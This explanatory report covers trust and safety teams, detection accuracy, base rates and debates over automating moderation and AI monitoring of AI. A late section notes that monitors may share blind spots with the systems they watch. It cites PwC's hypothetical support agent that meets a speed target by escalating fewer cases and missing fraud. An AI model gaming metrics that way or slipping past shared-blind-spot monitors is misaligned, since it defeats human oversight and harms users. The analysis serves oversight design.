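# Using AI to detect emerging risks, find vulnerabilities and monitor other AI systems

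## What trust and safety teams do, and how detection is measured

Trust and safety teams find and limit harm and abuse on online services and AI products. They write rules on what users may post or ask for, look for breaches, and decide what to do about the post or the account. They use software for much of this work, and more and more of that software is AI. Models scan uploads, search computer code and other models for flaws, and review records of what AI systems have done. The usual argument for giving AI even more of this work is that it can produce text, images, code and actions faster than people can check them, so AI will have to do much of the detection and monitoring. The strength of that argument depends a lot on the details of the work and on what it means to call a detection system accurate.

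### The teams

The field's membership body, the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), grew out of a 2018 conference on content moderation in Santa Clara, according to TSPA's *What We Do*. TSPA's *Key Functions and Roles* lists many jobs besides moderator. Policy staff write the rules. Operations staff run daily moderation and manage any outside contractors who do it. Engineers build the detection models and review tools, data scientists estimate how much rule-breaking there is, investigators trace networks of abusive accounts, and a separate group answers requests from the police. At a small company, one person may do several of these jobs. Reviewers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, number over 15,000, according to Meta's *Detecting violations*.

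AI companies have similar teams. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the one at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The team writes the usage policy, advises on training, tests models before release, bans accounts and investigates organised misuse. It also runs classifiers, models that give an item a label or a score (such as the probability that it is a scam), over live conversations. Social platforms mostly judge posts that other people can see and report, whereas a conversation with a chatbot usually has no audience. But the company can change the chatbot's replies, a remedy that platforms lack, because its own product writes them. When a classifier detects that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware, Anthropic's software can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that guides the model's answers, or in a narrow set of cases stop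 the model from answering.

### One video, from upload to appeal

TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), submitted to California's attorney general, describes how the company screens videos. When a user uploads a video, automated systems check its images, audio, title, description and keywords before anyone can watch it. If they find nothing, the video goes live. If they detect a possible violation with high confidence, they remove the video automatically, which TikTok reserves for clear-cut cases such as nudity. Less certain cases go to a human moderator, who removes the video or allows it.

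A video that has gone live may be reviewed again if a user reports it or if it gets so many views that the system sends it back for review. Reviewers cannot check everything at once, so the order of the queue matters. Meta ranks items by how severe the harm could be, how fast the content is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. Its reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on user reports, and too much of that time went on mild or plainly harmless posts.

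Instead of removing a video, TikTok can leave it on the platform but keep it out of the For You feed, its main stream of recommendations. It can also warn the user, suspend features or ban the account. A violation adds a strike that lapses after 90 days, and enough active strikes lead to a ban. The user receives a notice with the reason and can appeal, and a moderator then decides whether to restore the video. At Meta, if the second reviewer disagrees with the original removal, a third reviewer makes the decision. In busy periods, however, the company may not review every appeal, according to Meta's *Appealed content*. A user who has exhausted that process can appeal to the Oversight Board, which is separate from Meta's review teams. The board chooses which cases it hears, and its rulings bind Meta unless carrying them out could break the law, according to the Oversight Board's *How we do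 our work*.

All of these stages can go wrong on the same item. The British charity Full Fact posted a video in which one of its fact-checkers advised viewers on how to avoid misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. According to Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026), TikTok removed the video for "violent and criminal behaviour", said its automated systems had flagged it, and then rejected the charity's appeal. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

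At an AI company, the item is a conversation or an account. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that automated tools flag possible plans for violence. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the account's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, escalate it or find grounds for a ban, which the user can appeal. If the company sees an imminent and credible risk to others, it notifies the police. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, a more general page updated the following week, says only that staff "may review" flagged content, so it is unclear whether a person looks at every flag.

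### Flagging and deciding

That uncertainty matters because "automated moderation" can mean two things. It can mean automated detection, where software flags an item as a possible problem and a person may still decide what to do, or an automated decision, where software also acts on the item with no person involved. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system that uses the prediction to delete the post, demote it or send it to a reviewer. A company can therefore go from assisting its reviewers to bypassing them without retraining the model, by changing what the second system does with a given score.

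Platforms have added new detection tools over time without replacing the old ones. Facebook at first relied on user reports, according to its *How We Review Content* (2020), and software later took on more of the detection. Companies find known illegal images by matching, in which software computes a short digital fingerprint, or hash, from each uploaded file and compares it with lists that child-protection bodies compile. Matching finds only what someone has already found and listed. Keyword rules catch a forbidden word and its variants, regardless of what the sentence means. Trained classifiers learn from thousands of past human decisions, so they can score an image or phrase that is on no list. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can apply a policy written in ordinary prose. TikTok uses all of these tools, though it says it is only starting to use language models. At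 Anthropic, matching still produced 12,614 of the 15,079 child-safety reports that the company filed in the first half of 2026, while a classifier for unlisted material produced 2,018, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*.

### Three tasks

The pipeline above is for detecting harmful content and misuse by users. Its input is a steady stream of posts or conversations.

Finding weaknesses before someone exploits them is separate from monitoring, and ideally happens before there is any activity to watch. It includes searching software for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail). OpenAI hired trust and safety specialists for red teaming before it released ChatGPT, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Navigating Trust and Safety in the World of Generative AI*. Anthropic tested a tool that lets Claude operate a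 computer and concluded that the tool could help people generate and distribute spam. Before launch, the company built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

The remaining task is monitoring AI systems in use, where the AI system itself may be the source of harm. An *agent* is an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running code or browsing the web, to finish a task. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a new message after each answer, an agent may take many steps before a person looks at any of them. A *transcript* is the full record of a model's instructions, writing and actions, including any commands an agent ran and the results. A *monitor* is a model or program that reads another AI system's transcripts or actions and raises alerts. Its job is roughly that of the upload scanner for videos, and someone still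 has to decide what happens after an alert.

The same staff can work on more than one of these tasks. One Anthropic research team, for example, covers automated red teaming and monitoring for both misuse by users and misalignment, meaning behaviour that the model's developers did not intend. But a good result on one task is weak evidence about another, partly because the errors are distributed so differently.

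### Precision, recall and the base rate

Four quantities describe how well a detector does. Each assumes that a careful human judgement has established which items really violate the rules.

- **Precision** = correct flags ÷ all flags
- **Recall** = correct flags ÷ all violating items
- **False positive rate** = wrong flags ÷ all harmless items
- **Base rate** = violating items ÷ all items examined

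When violations are rare, a classifier with high recall and a low false positive rate can still be wrong about most of the items it flags. For example, a service might examine 1,000,000 items, of which 0.1% violate its rules, using a classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The classifier flags 950 of the 1,000 violating items and misses 50. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless items, which is 9,990. Only 950 of the 10,940 flags are correct, a precision of about 8.7%. A reviewer would have to open eleven or twelve flagged items, on average, to find one real violation. If software removed every flagged item, more than nine in ten removals would be mistakes.

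The same classifier looks very different where violations are common:

| | Base rate 0.1% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Violating items | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Correct flags | 950 | 47,500 |
| Missed violations | 50 | 2,500 |
| Harmless items | 999,000 | 950,000 |
| Wrong flags | 9,990 | 9,500 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 83.3% |

The general relation is:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ [recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

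At a base rate of 50%, as in a test set with equal numbers of good and bad examples, the formula gives a precision of 99%. A classifier can therefore score very well on a balanced test and still overwhelm its reviewers with false alarms on real traffic. Overall accuracy, the share of all items judged correctly, is also misleading. In the 0.1% case, the classifier is right about 99.0% of the time, but a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

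One way to raise precision is to lower the false positive rate, but it has to fall a long way. At a base rate of 0.1% and the same recall, it must drop to about 0.095% before half the flags are right. Another way is to check the flagged items again. Suppose a second classifier with the same error rates examines only the 10,940 flagged items, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's. It keeps about 902 of the real violations and about 100 of the harmless items, so precision rises to 90% while overall recall falls to 90%. This is a good argument for building detection in stages, but the gain will be much smaller if both classifiers make mistakes on the same posts.

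Companies also adjust the score at which the software acts. A lower threshold catches more violations but also more harmless posts. Meta gives the example of three nearly identical images. The first carries a false headline about public health, the second is a screenshot of the first with a computer's menu bar along the top, and the third changes two small words, which makes the headline true. A strict matcher misses the screenshot, while a looser one also removes the true version. Meta says that this kind of error would remove millions of harmless posts across its service.

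### What the published figures leave out

Precision is fairly easy to estimate, because staff can re-check a sample of the flags. Recall is harder, because staff have to look for violations among unflagged items. In the 0.1% example, only about one unflagged item in 20,000 is a violation, so a random sample of 10,000 would more likely than not contain none. Recall is even harder to estimate for software flaws, because there is no complete list of flaws to sample from.

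Company reports mostly give other numbers, which are easy to mistake for these. Meta's *How technology detects violations* states that for most categories, technology finds over 90% of the content Meta acts on before anyone reports it. This figure is not recall, because the total excludes violating posts that neither software nor users found. It also doesn't show how many of the flags a person reviewed. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that newer systems for detecting adult sexual solicitation cut "the rate of mistakes" by over 60%, but it doesn't define the rate. The term could describe either the share of flags that are wrong or the share of harmless items that are flagged, which are 91% and 1% in the worked example.

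Appeals don't reliably show how many bans were mistaken. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, which is under 0.4% of all bans but over 10% of appeals. If the users who never appealed had been just as likely to have a good case, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistaken. The true number could be anywhere between 42,000 and 1.2 million, or outside that range, since people who think their ban was unjust are presumably more likely to appeal, and some give up.

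Davy, an Oxford Internet Institute researcher and former trust and safety data scientist, examined such a case in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. Meta's actions against adult nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled in one quarter in late 2024, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that at least some of the increase was wrongful removal. Outsiders cannot work out how much, because Meta does not publish its precision. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report on their moderation, but it requires "indicators of accuracy" only for automated systems, and Davy considers those reported so far essentially meaningless. In 2019, an expert group that Facebook had commissioned urged the company to publish precision and recall. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate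 such figures, although it was already using them internally. More than six years later, Davy found that it still had not released them.

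## Four views on how much of the work to hand to AI

Companies publish little about precision and recall, so arguments over automation mostly rest on other evidence, such as the amount of content, the harm that mistakes do and the number of staff available to check flags. There are roughly four positions, which overlap partly because the people who hold them often have different tasks in mind. Someone could easily accept two or three of them.

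### Models decide most cases and people audit them

The consulting firm PwC set out a detailed version of this position in July 2026. Its argument, in PwC's *The future of content moderation* (2026), runs roughly as follows:

1. Generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, can create risks at a scale and speed that people cannot realistically evaluate on their own.
2. Automated systems can already make most routine moderation decisions.
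3. Hard cases, such as new kinds of harm, appeals and failures of the AI itself, are becoming more common and need expert judgement.
4. Demand is too unpredictable for companies to meet it just by hiring more reviewers.
5. Therefore AI should find problems and decide the routine cases, while people take the hard cases and audit the AI.

PwC describes four ways of dividing the work:

| Arrangement | Who decides | PwC's example |
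|---|---|---|
| Human only | An expert, without help from AI | A new category of harm with no precedent |
| Expert-in-the-loop | AI makes the initial decision, and an expert reviews flagged, uncertain or high-risk cases before the company acts | Appeals and new harms |
| Expert-over-the-loop | AI acts on its own, and an expert audits its output from time to time and recalibrates it | A monthly review of the AI's performance |
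| Fully automated | AI decides and acts, and people oversee only the system as a whole | Spam and known child abuse images |

An expert in the loop can stop a mistaken removal before it happens, provided the AI sends them the case. An expert over the loop reviews removals the AI has already made, so the process is an automated decision followed by an audit. If a fault began the day after a monthly review and led the AI to wrongly remove 1,000 posts a day, about 30,000 posts would be gone before the next review.

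PwC's *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluator agent", a language model that judges content against a written policy. The model works through the case and the policy step by step, then writes a decision with its reasons and a confidence score. Decisions with a high score take effect at once, while cases with a low score go to a specialist. A separate AI agent then assesses the first one's performance and recommends improvements. PwC would start with high-volume tasks that have clear rules, and it says autonomous decisions may be premature where the answer depends on context and changing social norms.

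PwC suggests piloting such an agent on 1,000 or more cases alongside human reviewers. That may be enough to estimate precision if the cases come from a queue of flagged items. But it isn't enough to estimate recall reliably when violations are rare, because a random sample of that size would contain few or none.

The gaming platform Roblox makes a stronger claim than PwC does. In The Star's *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job*, a Bloomberg report, the company says that moderating its text and audio by hand would take "hundreds of thousands" of people working around the clock. It also says it uses AI only where the AI has significantly higher precision and recall than people working at scale. If Roblox is right about a given type of content, having a person decide each case would make moderation less accurate as well as slower. This is probably the best argument for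 automated decisions, but it depends on accuracy figures that outsiders would need to check.

The evidence in PwC's *How emerging AI threats are reshaping Trust and Safety risk* (2026) is mixed. The report cites an analysis of the EU's public database of moderation decisions, in which software accounts for 97% of detections on major platforms and makes more than half of removal decisions on its own. Those figures measure how common automation is, not how often it is right. The report's main example of AI-generated risk is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, which found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in existing software but didn't create them. A better example is a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025. PwC reports that people chose the targets and Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, at a speed that Anthropic called "impossible" for human operators.

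PwC also reports that 85% of US respondents believe new technologies and harms are arising faster than organisations can respond. In May 2026, PwC surveyed 2,000 American adults from the general public, not trust and safety staff, and asked whether new technologies were creating threats faster than "groups can respond". The 85% combines those who answered "much faster" and "somewhat faster", and another 9% thought institutions were keeping pace. The survey is decent evidence that the public is worried, but not that human review has failed or that AI would do better, because PwC asked about neither.

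PwC sells advice on these changes, and its report urges companies to run pilots with "specialized partners". In one chapter, PwC predicts that the cost of each additional case will approach zero, but in another it warns that AI at scale doesn't automatically cost less than human reviewers.

### Models assist and people decide

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, accepts that companies will keep automating moderation. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a pair of posts for the group, ask under what conditions they should do so. Their case is roughly this:

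1. Judging speech requires knowledge of language, culture and context, and automated systems often get these wrong.
2. The mistakes fall disproportionately on journalists, activists, artists and marginalised groups.
3. People can interpret context, and users need a chance to explain what the software missed.
4. Companies have not yet adopted many of the safeguards that would let outsiders find and correct the mistakes.
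5. Therefore software should flag and rank content, people should handle sensitive cases and decide every appeal, and companies should account publicly for the results.

York and McSherry grant that automation can spare moderators from viewing horrific material, but add that the people who train the models face much the same problem. They also cite a 2020 warning from Human Rights Watch that removals may be destroying evidence of serious crimes, with no way to know how much. This harm doesn't appear in an ordinary count of mistakes, because removing a video of an atrocity may be correct under a rule against graphic violence and still destroy evidence.

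The most striking figure in the second post comes from internal Meta documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked. York and McSherry write that Meta's systems for detecting terrorist content "incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time". It isn't clear what the 77% is a share of. If it were a false positive rate, the systems would have deleted about three in four of the nonviolent Arabic posts they examined, which is hard to believe. More likely, about three in four of the Arabic posts they deleted were nonviolent, a precision of 23%, which would still be very poor. The documents are also at least five years old, so the figure can't show how well current language models do.

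The posts end with eight recommendations. Companies should keep people in charge of appeals, disclose when they use automation, audit it for bias (especially in conflict zones and in languages with little training data), assess its effect on human rights and hold outside vendors to the same standards. York and McSherry also ask lawmakers not to require automated moderation, openly or in effect, and not to dictate design choices that favour or disfavour particular speech.

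York and McSherry want companies to commit to the Santa Clara Principles, a set of moderation standards from civil-society groups. The principles allow automated removal without human review when there is "sufficiently high confidence" in the quality and accuracy of the process. PwC could accept that wording. The disagreement is over how high the confidence should be and who gets to see the evidence for it.

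The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that runs Canada's tip line for online child sexual exploitation, also wants people involved in the work, but because it fears that abuse will stay online, whereas EFF mostly fears wrongful removal. Its director of technology, Lloyd Richardson, told Bloomberg that using AI to shrink trust and safety teams "will reduce safety overall" and that "You need human beings." In older parliamentary testimony on openparliament.ca, he argued that a classifier will never detect everything or match the accuracy of human moderators, so companies should use it in addition to them. He also holds companies responsible for what their AI does, and told senators in May 2026 that a company whose chatbot suggests suicide to a user can't disclaim responsibility for the answer (Senate of Canada, *Evidence*, 2026).

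The Centre automates much of its own work. Its Project Arachnid system crawls the web and uses hash matching to find copies of abuse images that analysts have already verified. When it finds a match, it automatically sends a removal notice to the website or hosting company. It then checks the address every 24 hours and sends more notices until the image is gone. Analysts review suspect images that have no match. A person judges each image once, and the software applies that judgement to every later copy. This works because a known abuse image is illegal wherever it appears. It would work much less well for slurs, because the same word can be an attack in one post and a quotation in another.

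The two groups disagree about the law. In *Project Arachnid* (2021), the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity, asked governments to require automated detection on platforms that carry users' content and to set standards for human moderation. York and McSherry oppose laws that mandate automated moderation. A rule limited to matching known abuse images might narrow the disagreement, but the Centre recommended a broader rule.

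### More detection needs more people to check and fix

Human review also has an obvious cost, which is the time of the people who do it. Some security researchers and maintainers of open-source software (programs whose code anyone may inspect and reuse) think this time is now the main constraint. Their argument applies to harmful content too:

1. AI has made it cheap to find possible problems.
2. A finding protects nobody until someone confirms it and then removes the content or repairs the flaw.
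3. Confirming and repairing take scarce expert time, and false findings use up the same time as real ones.
4. Therefore more detection, without more capacity to check and fix, lengthens the queue and can delay the urgent cases in it.

In software, triaging a report means checking whether the problem is real, how serious it is and who should fix it. A maintainer may have to reproduce the flaw, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and release a new version. Someone with an AI tool can produce a plausible report in minutes, and so can easily create more work than the recipient has time for.

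Project Arachnid shows the same imbalance. In June 2021 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection had 32.8 million suspect images and videos that nobody had assessed, and it said that detection far outpaced the people available. It reported that the backlog had reached 35 million by 2022, even with 11 organisations helping. Between its launch in 2017 and July 2026, the system sent more than 126 million items for review, and the network had 76 analysts in 17 countries by the end of that period, according to the Centre's *A world leader in reducing the availability of child sexual abuse material*. That is about 1.7 million items per analyst, which would take each of them about 576 eight-hour days to review at ten seconds per item. The total is cumulative, so it doesn't show how many items are still waiting.

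Generative AI may lengthen this queue. The Centre's crawler could not tell AI-generated images from authentic ones without human review, according to Future of Good's *Canadian Centre for Child Protection warns of “growing wave” of online abuse*.

After an image is confirmed, the hosting company still has to remove it. Between 2018 and 2020, hosting companies usually removed images within a day of Project Arachnid's notice, but 10% of the images stayed up for more than 42 days. Nearly half of the images in its notices were ones it had already flagged to the same company. A better detector would have done little about either problem, because the Centre had already found and reported these images. The companies needed to remove images faster and block repeat uploads.

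Some moderators say that poor AI tools take up time too. Bloomberg interviewed 13 moderators, and 12 said the tools made their jobs harder. One, who screens African videos for TikTok, has less time for more urgent cases because the AI's labels need correcting. A former moderator for a Meta contractor said that mistaken removals led to appeals, which he had to handle on top of his daily quota. Meta replied that mistakes make up a small portion of removals. Thirteen interviews can't show how common these problems are, and the moderators have reason to worry about their jobs.

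Automation can also reduce people's workload. TikTok told Bloomberg that its moderators removed 60% fewer shocking or graphic videos as software took on more of them. The effect on workload depends largely on whether a tool resolves cases or only flags them for people to review. PwC would address the shortage by letting AI do the checking as well, at least when it is confident, which would make the reliability of AI checks more important.

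### AI that checks AI needs an independent check

The remaining position is about AI supervision of other AI systems, whether those systems moderate posts or carry out tasks as agents. Some researchers who test AI models, both inside and outside the companies that build them, worry about this. Put as an argument:

1. AI systems that learned from similar data, by similar methods, tend to have some of the same weaknesses.
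2. A monitor may therefore miss the failures that it most needs to catch, and a trick that fools the system may fool the monitor too.
3. When both are wrong about the same case, their agreement looks like confirmation.
4. Therefore nobody should rely on AI to supervise AI without checks that fail in different ways, such as human review, other technical methods or outside evaluators with access to the records.

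In the blog post *Who watches the automated watchmen*, a former Meta worker now at Checkstep, which sells content moderation software, answers the title's question with "it's not more automation." Checkstep has a commercial interest in the debate, and so does Teleperformance, which told Bloomberg that human moderators remain essential and employs thousands of them.

PwC's evaluator agent has two safeguards. The first is the model's own confidence score, which helps only if the score is low when the model is wrong, because mistakes with high scores never reach the specialist. The second is an "independent AI agent" that assesses performance, but it may make the same mistakes as the model.

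Suppose an AI moderator makes 100 wrong removals and an AI auditor catches 90% of mistakes in tests. If the auditor's failures are unrelated to the moderator's, it misses about 10. Now suppose that 60 of the 100 come from a phrase in some dialect that both models misread. The auditor finds none of those and 36 of the other 40, so it misses 64. The company would also underestimate its error rate, because if it assumed that the 36 mistakes found were 90% of the total, it would estimate that there were only 40.

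This can happen when companies train on the same data. Richardson told the Canadian senators about a collection of supposedly adult pornography that many developers use to train nudity classifiers. The Centre found child sexual abuse material in it, mostly of teenagers. He raised this as an ethical failure, but it could also be a technical one. If developers label those images as showing adults, several companies' classifiers could learn the same mistake, and the companies couldn't rely on one classifier to catch it in another.

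An AI system can also meet its target in a way that weakens human checks on it. PwC gives the hypothetical example of a customer-support agent trained to reduce response times. The agent closes cases quickly, sends fewer of them to people and misses signs of fraud. An evaluator agent that decides which cases to escalate could go wrong in the same way, particularly if the company rewards it for clearing the queue.

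AI monitors can still be useful. Even in the bad case above, the auditor finds 36 mistakes that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. PwC also recommends periodic audits by specialists. These are independent checks if the specialists look at a random sample of cases and judge each one before seeing the AI's answer. An audit of only the AI's low-confidence cases would miss the mistakes it made with high confidence.

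### Where the views agree and where they part

Almost everyone cited here wants people to make the most serious decisions. PwC reserves some high-severity decisions for experts working without AI. Discord told Bloomberg that it wants people involved "especially for severe enforcement decisions". Meta is replacing some of its outside moderators with AI (Bloomberg Government, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026), but people will still play a large role in reports to law enforcement and in account appeals (EMARKETER, *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale*). Many also support using AI with regular human correction. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, argues that AI tools can help detect extremist speech when human moderators continually refine them.

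The agreement is weaker than it sounds, because a person can be responsible for a decision without having made it. PwC wants a "clearly responsible human authority" for every AI-enabled decision, and a manager who never saw the case could fill that role. York and McSherry want a person to read the user's explanation and decide the appeal. Better data wouldn't fully resolve this difference, since they treat moderation as a matter of fundamental rights as well as accuracy. Much of the rest of the dispute, however, depends on questions that evidence could answer:

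1. Is there too much material for people to review, even after software has filtered it and people look only at samples and the riskiest items? PwC's argument needs the answer to be yes.
2. Do models make fewer mistakes than people on the same items, including items that depend on dialect or context? Roblox says its models do where it uses them, while Richardson and EFF are doubtful.
3. Can AI detect a new kind of harm before anyone has written a rule against it? PwC expects AI to help find emerging risks, but it leaves decisions about unprecedented ones to experts.
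4. When AI finds more software vulnerabilities, do maintainers repair more of them in time, or does the queue just get longer?
5. How often do AI monitors miss the same failures as the systems they watch?
6. Do the people who review an AI's decisions have enough time and information to notice when it is wrong?

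## Whether the volume is beyond human review

PwC bases its case for automation on the claim that people cannot realistically review what AI now helps to produce. Whether that is true depends on what they have to review. Thousands of people could check every decision the big platforms make about European users' posts, but looking at every post before it goes live would take about a million people at Meta alone.

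### Checking decisions and screening everything

The best public count of moderation decisions comes from the EU. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes or restricts a user's content must explain why and send a record of the decision, called a statement of reasons, to a public database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the 630.27 million statements that eight large social platforms filed in the second half of 2025, or about 3.4 million a day.

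Checking every one of these decisions would take about 9,500 human reviewers on duty each day, if each spent a minute per decision and reviewed for six hours a day. The minute and the six hours are assumptions, since platforms don't publish either figure in these records. If each reviewer worked five days in seven, platforms would need about 13,300 employees, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. Meta alone has over 15,000 reviewers worldwide, so this is expensive but feasible. At three minutes per decision, the number on duty each day would rise to about 28,500.

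The same method gives very different answers for other kinds of review:

| What people would review | Items per day | Assumed time each | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Eight platforms' decisions, from the EU database | 3.4 million | 1 minute | 9,500 |
| Eight platforms' decisions, from their own reports | 4.3 million | 1 minute | 12,000 |
| All platforms' decisions in the EU database | 21 million | 1 minute | 59,000 |
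| Every flag behind the eight platforms' decisions, at 8.7% precision | 39 million | 1 minute | 110,000 |
| Everything users post on Facebook and Instagram | 2.2 billion | 10 seconds | 1,000,000 |

The second row is there because the platforms' transparency reports and the database give different totals. The reports list about 794 million actions that the platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules, well above the number in the database. The third row uses the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, which in early September 2026 held 3.80 billion statements from 367 platforms for the previous 180 days. Unsafe or prohibited products and missing consumer information were among the most common violations, so many of these decisions probably concern online shops rather than social media.

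The fourth row matters most for daily work, because reviewers usually receive flags and must reject the wrong ones. Its figure is based on the assumption that every decision in the first row was correct and that the detector had the 8.7% precision from the earlier worked example. At the 83.3% precision in that example's other column, the number of reviewers needed falls from 110,000 to about 11,400. A better detector can therefore reduce the number of reviewers needed by more than a large fall in harmful content would.

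For the last row, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the content that people produce on Facebook and Instagram at "hundreds of billions" of pieces a quarter, and the calculation uses 200 billion. If all 15,000 of Meta's reviewers worked every day, each would have about 0.15 seconds per piece. Software therefore has to do the first pass, and even the critics of automation in the previous section accept that companies will use it.

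People can still measure how much harmful content is on a service without reading all of it. Meta puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15% to 0.16%. A random sample of 100,000 items at that rate would contain about 150 violations, enough to estimate the rate to within about 16%. At ten seconds an item, one person could review the sample in 46 working days. But the result depends on how reviewers label the sample. Meta's figure for adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and the company attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow. Meta now also uses AI to help with this measurement, which could make the estimates cheaper but could also weaken a check on the AI that moderates content.

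### The moderators platforms declare

*Trading nuance for scale* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) gives the number of human moderators, taken from the platforms' transparency reports for 2023. The table compares those numbers with the number of reviewers each platform would need to check its late-2025 decisions at one minute per decision.

| Platform | Statements, second half of 2025 | Reviewers needed on duty | Moderators declared, 2023 |
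|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook and Instagram | 237.2 million | 3,580 | 1,362 |
| TikTok | 169.3 million | 2,560 | 5,827 |
| Pinterest | 169.1 million | 2,550 | 1,963 |
| YouTube | 51.9 million | 780 | 1,974 |
| Snapchat | 2.5 million | 40 | 1,545 |
| X | 0.2 million | 3 | 2,496 |
| LinkedIn | 0.2 million | 3 | 146 |

The platforms declared about 15,300 moderators in total, and the calculation requires 9,500. But the figures in the two columns are two years apart, and platforms don't count moderators in the same way. YouTube declared 6,024 in its report for late 2025 without explaining the number. The moderators also already have work to do, including reviewing flags that lead to no action and therefore to no statement. The comparison is useful mainly as an order-of-magnitude estimate, which suggests that checking every decision might mean doubling the workforce.

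The row for X shows that the data can be incomplete. X needs only three reviewers in this table because it submits almost nothing to the database. Its own report lists 20.87 million actions under its rules, which would need about 315 reviewers.

Totals can also hide shortages in particular languages. In 2023, YouTube had 176 moderators who spoke French but only 24 who spoke Dutch, while TikTok had 687 and 167. The law doesn't require platforms to record the language of the content they act on, so outsiders can't tell whether the Dutch speakers have a longer queue.

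### How much software already decides

The platforms already automate some of this work, but it is hard to say how much. Trujillo and colleagues found that automation ranged from nearly full to almost none. TikTok handled 91% of its statements by fully automated means. Pinterest labelled 99% of its decisions as partly automated and said that software had not detected the content. X labelled nearly all of its decisions as manual.

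Some of these labels are hard to believe. X's records show people handling practically every item on the day a user created it, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. Facebook and Instagram labelled no statements as fully automated, although their transparency reports describe extensive automated moderation. Pinterest also reported far more automation in its transparency report than in its statements. These three platforms filed almost two-thirds of the 630 million statements, so nobody can reliably calculate the overall share of fully automated decisions from the database. If TikTok's labels are right, that share is at least 24% from TikTok's decisions alone.

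The European Commission puts the share at 43% across all 367 platforms. If Meta and Pinterest still label their decisions as they did in 2025, the true share is probably higher. PwC's figure of more than half comes from the same database and has the same weakness.

Papaevangelou and Votta examined 439 million statements from the same eight platforms, covering four months from September 2023. They concluded that platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically, and that automated decisions were faster. In France, where TikTok relied more on manual detection, its median delay was over 30 days. YouTube's could exceed 100 days. This is a correlation, and platforms presumably give people the harder cases, which may explain some of the delay.

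Their data also allow a rough test of whether the workload is growing. The eight platforms filed about 3.6 million statements a day in late 2023 and about 3.4 million a day in late 2025, even though generative AI spread widely in between. A large fall at TikTok offset rises at Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and YouTube, and platforms may have changed what they report. The figures are weak evidence about the amount of harmful content, but they count against the idea that the number of moderation decisions has grown enormously.

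The database can't show how many of those decisions concerned AI-generated content. It has a label for synthetic media, but TikTok never used it and X applied it to almost everything it reported.

### What AI adds

Better counts exist for child sexual abuse material, because specialist organisations collect reports of it. US companies must report suspected material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). The number of reports with a link to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC. Reports rose 22-fold from 2024 to 2025, but the amount of AI-generated abuse material may not have grown as much.

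Most of the rise came from Amazon's scan of its own training data. Before training its models, Amazon scanned billions of images and videos from the public web and removed anything that might be abuse material. It was not searching for AI-generated images. Amazon sent NCMEC 1,098,047 reports from this scan. It later had people review them, found that 99.60% were false positives, and retracted all but 4,376.

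This is an example of the base-rate problem on a large scale. Assuming Amazon scanned two billion files, its tool wrongly flagged only about 0.05% of the harmless ones, yet almost all of the resulting reports were wrong. At a minute per report, 50 people could have checked them all in about three months, before Amazon sent any. Human review was lacking much more because Amazon sent the reports without checking them first than because there were too many to check.

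NCMEC got little from the reports in the meantime. Amazon and its subsidiaries had made 64,195 reports of all kinds in 2024. In The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting line, called the surge an outlier and said that Amazon had provided "very little to almost no information" with the reports. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society traced how press coverage also misled the public by presenting NCMEC's 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of 2025 as a flood of AI-made images, although 380,000 of them came from Amazon.

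Excluding Amazon's reports, NCMEC counted more than 182,000 reports in 2025 that involved people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. If the 67,000 reports from 2024 are comparable, that is still a serious increase, perhaps by a factor of 2.7. But these reports are under 1% of the 21.3 million of all kinds in NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Changes in the law also add to the total. Reports of online enticement rose by 158% and reports of child sex trafficking by 323%, partly because a 2024 law required companies to report both.

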